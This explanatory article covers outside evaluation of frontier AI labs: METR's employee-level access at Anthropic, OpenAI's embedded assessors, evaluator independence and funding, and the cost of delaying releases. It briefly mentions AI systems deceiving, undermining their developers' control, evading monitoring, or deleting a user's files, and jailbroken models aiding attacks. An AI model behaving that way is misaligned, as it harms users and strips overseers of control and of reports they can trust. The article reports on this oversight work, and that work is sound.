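After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic pledged in June 2026 to give designated US government partners earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. The pledge also covers the models' safeguards, which officials could attack, with help from Anthropic's technical staff, before a broad release. Anthropic did not promise to publish the officials' findings or to wait for their approval. A hospital or a bank therefore still depends on what Anthropic and the government choose to disclose.

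The White House accord of 29 September is broader but looser. President Trump and six technology companies signed it and pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and its main effect so far may be to give companies a public commitment to cite, as OpenAI did when it announced its own outside assessors in November.

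The most ambitious check began in October at Anthropic, which had promised the month before to embed independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, and METR can question those publicly without revealing the redacted information.

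That is much better than the usual arrangement, in which testers get a few days with a model and the developer summarises their results. But Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish. Its review is arguably the more relevant one for a reader interested in safeguards against weapons.

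Altman had promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI in September as well. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups.

| Assessor | What it will examine at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers |
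| METR | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

Apollo Research is sending six people for four months, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project.

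Critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concluded that the programme did not meet the September pledge.

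He is right about the wording, at least for now. An employee who could talk only to approved colleagues and read none of their messages would not have ordinary employee access. Even so, the assessors may find things that a short test before launch would miss, because they can follow a model through training.

The four projects deal mostly with whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its monitoring would detect it if they didn't. None centres on whether a customer could jailbreak the finished product to get help with a weapon. The public may therefore learn a good deal from the pilots about incidents like the one at Hugging Face, but little about jailbreaks.

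Outside assessors also learn less when a developer's staff fear for their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC story reposted by Formosa Deportiva. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak, but OpenAI disputed his account.

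By the end of November, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed up its first assessors. The developers still choose who evaluates them and decide when to release. Funding is also unsettled. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC who would pay evaluators and how they could build a viable business. If the developer pays, an evaluator that publishes an unfavorable report may worry about its next contract. A common fund that assigned evaluators to companies would make them less dependent on the developers they assess.

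### The price of waiting

A company sees the drawbacks of a delay immediately. OpenAI wrote that its new security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. Competitors may also gain customers during a delay. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI paused some of its training in August, Anthropic was insisting that its own safeguards were solid enough to carry on, and both companies were preparing to go public.

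The cost of a failed safeguard is uncertain, and much of it may fall on people outside the company, so the company and the public can reach opposite conclusions from the same test results. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $200 million and reduce the chance of a serious failure from 5% to 2%. If a failure would cost the company $3 billion in lost sales and legal claims, waiting saves it an expected $90 million (3% of $3 billion). That is less than the cost of the delay, so on those numbers the company should release now. But if the failure would do $10 billion of harm in total, including harm to people who never used the product, waiting saves an expected $300 million and is clearly worthwhile.

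Zuckerberg argues that companies already have strong reasons to be careful, because people won't use agents that ignore their wishes and developers face significant liability for harm. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, similarly thinks market pressure will hold companies to account, ETV Bharat reports. This argument is persuasive for an assistant that deletes its owner's files, since the owner will notice and complain. It is much less persuasive for a jailbroken model that helps somebody attack a stranger, because the user got what they wanted and the victim wasn't a customer.

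Legal liability can make the developer bear some of the stranger's loss, if the victim can trace the harm to its model. Outside verification lets customers reward a company that waited. Suppose a credible test result would win the developer in the example $120 million in contracts from cautious buyers. The net cost of its delay would fall from $200 million to $80 million, which is less than the $90 million it expects to save. Without the test, those buyers can't distinguish it from a competitor that merely claims to have been careful.

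Verification can also make a failure harder to excuse, because a developer that releases a product after METR has publicly warned about it can't easily call the result unforeseeable. That should make executives more cautious, but it also gives them a reason to restrict what evaluators see or publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication out of concern for trade secrets, though Anthropic later became more open in its negotiations with evaluators.

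Competition remains the hardest part. Forlini (2026) writes in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that a coordinated slowdown depends on every company joining, since one that refuses puts pressure on all the others. Zuckerberg has refused to join. Muse had topped Apple's App Store, Meta was selling subscriptions at $20 and $100 a month, and OpenAI had already responded with a rival product.

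The argument applies better to a long, industry-wide slowdown than to one product. OpenAI held Astra back for several weeks and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without any agreement from Meta. But the longer a delay lasts, the more a company stands to lose by waiting alone, and both Anthropic's revised policy and OpenAI's 2025 clause allow for that. Evaluators who worked inside several companies could ease the problem by confirming that competitors were also holding back models that had failed their tests. METR now works inside two of them, but its agreements cover each company separately, and Meta has no comparable arrangement that outsiders can examine.
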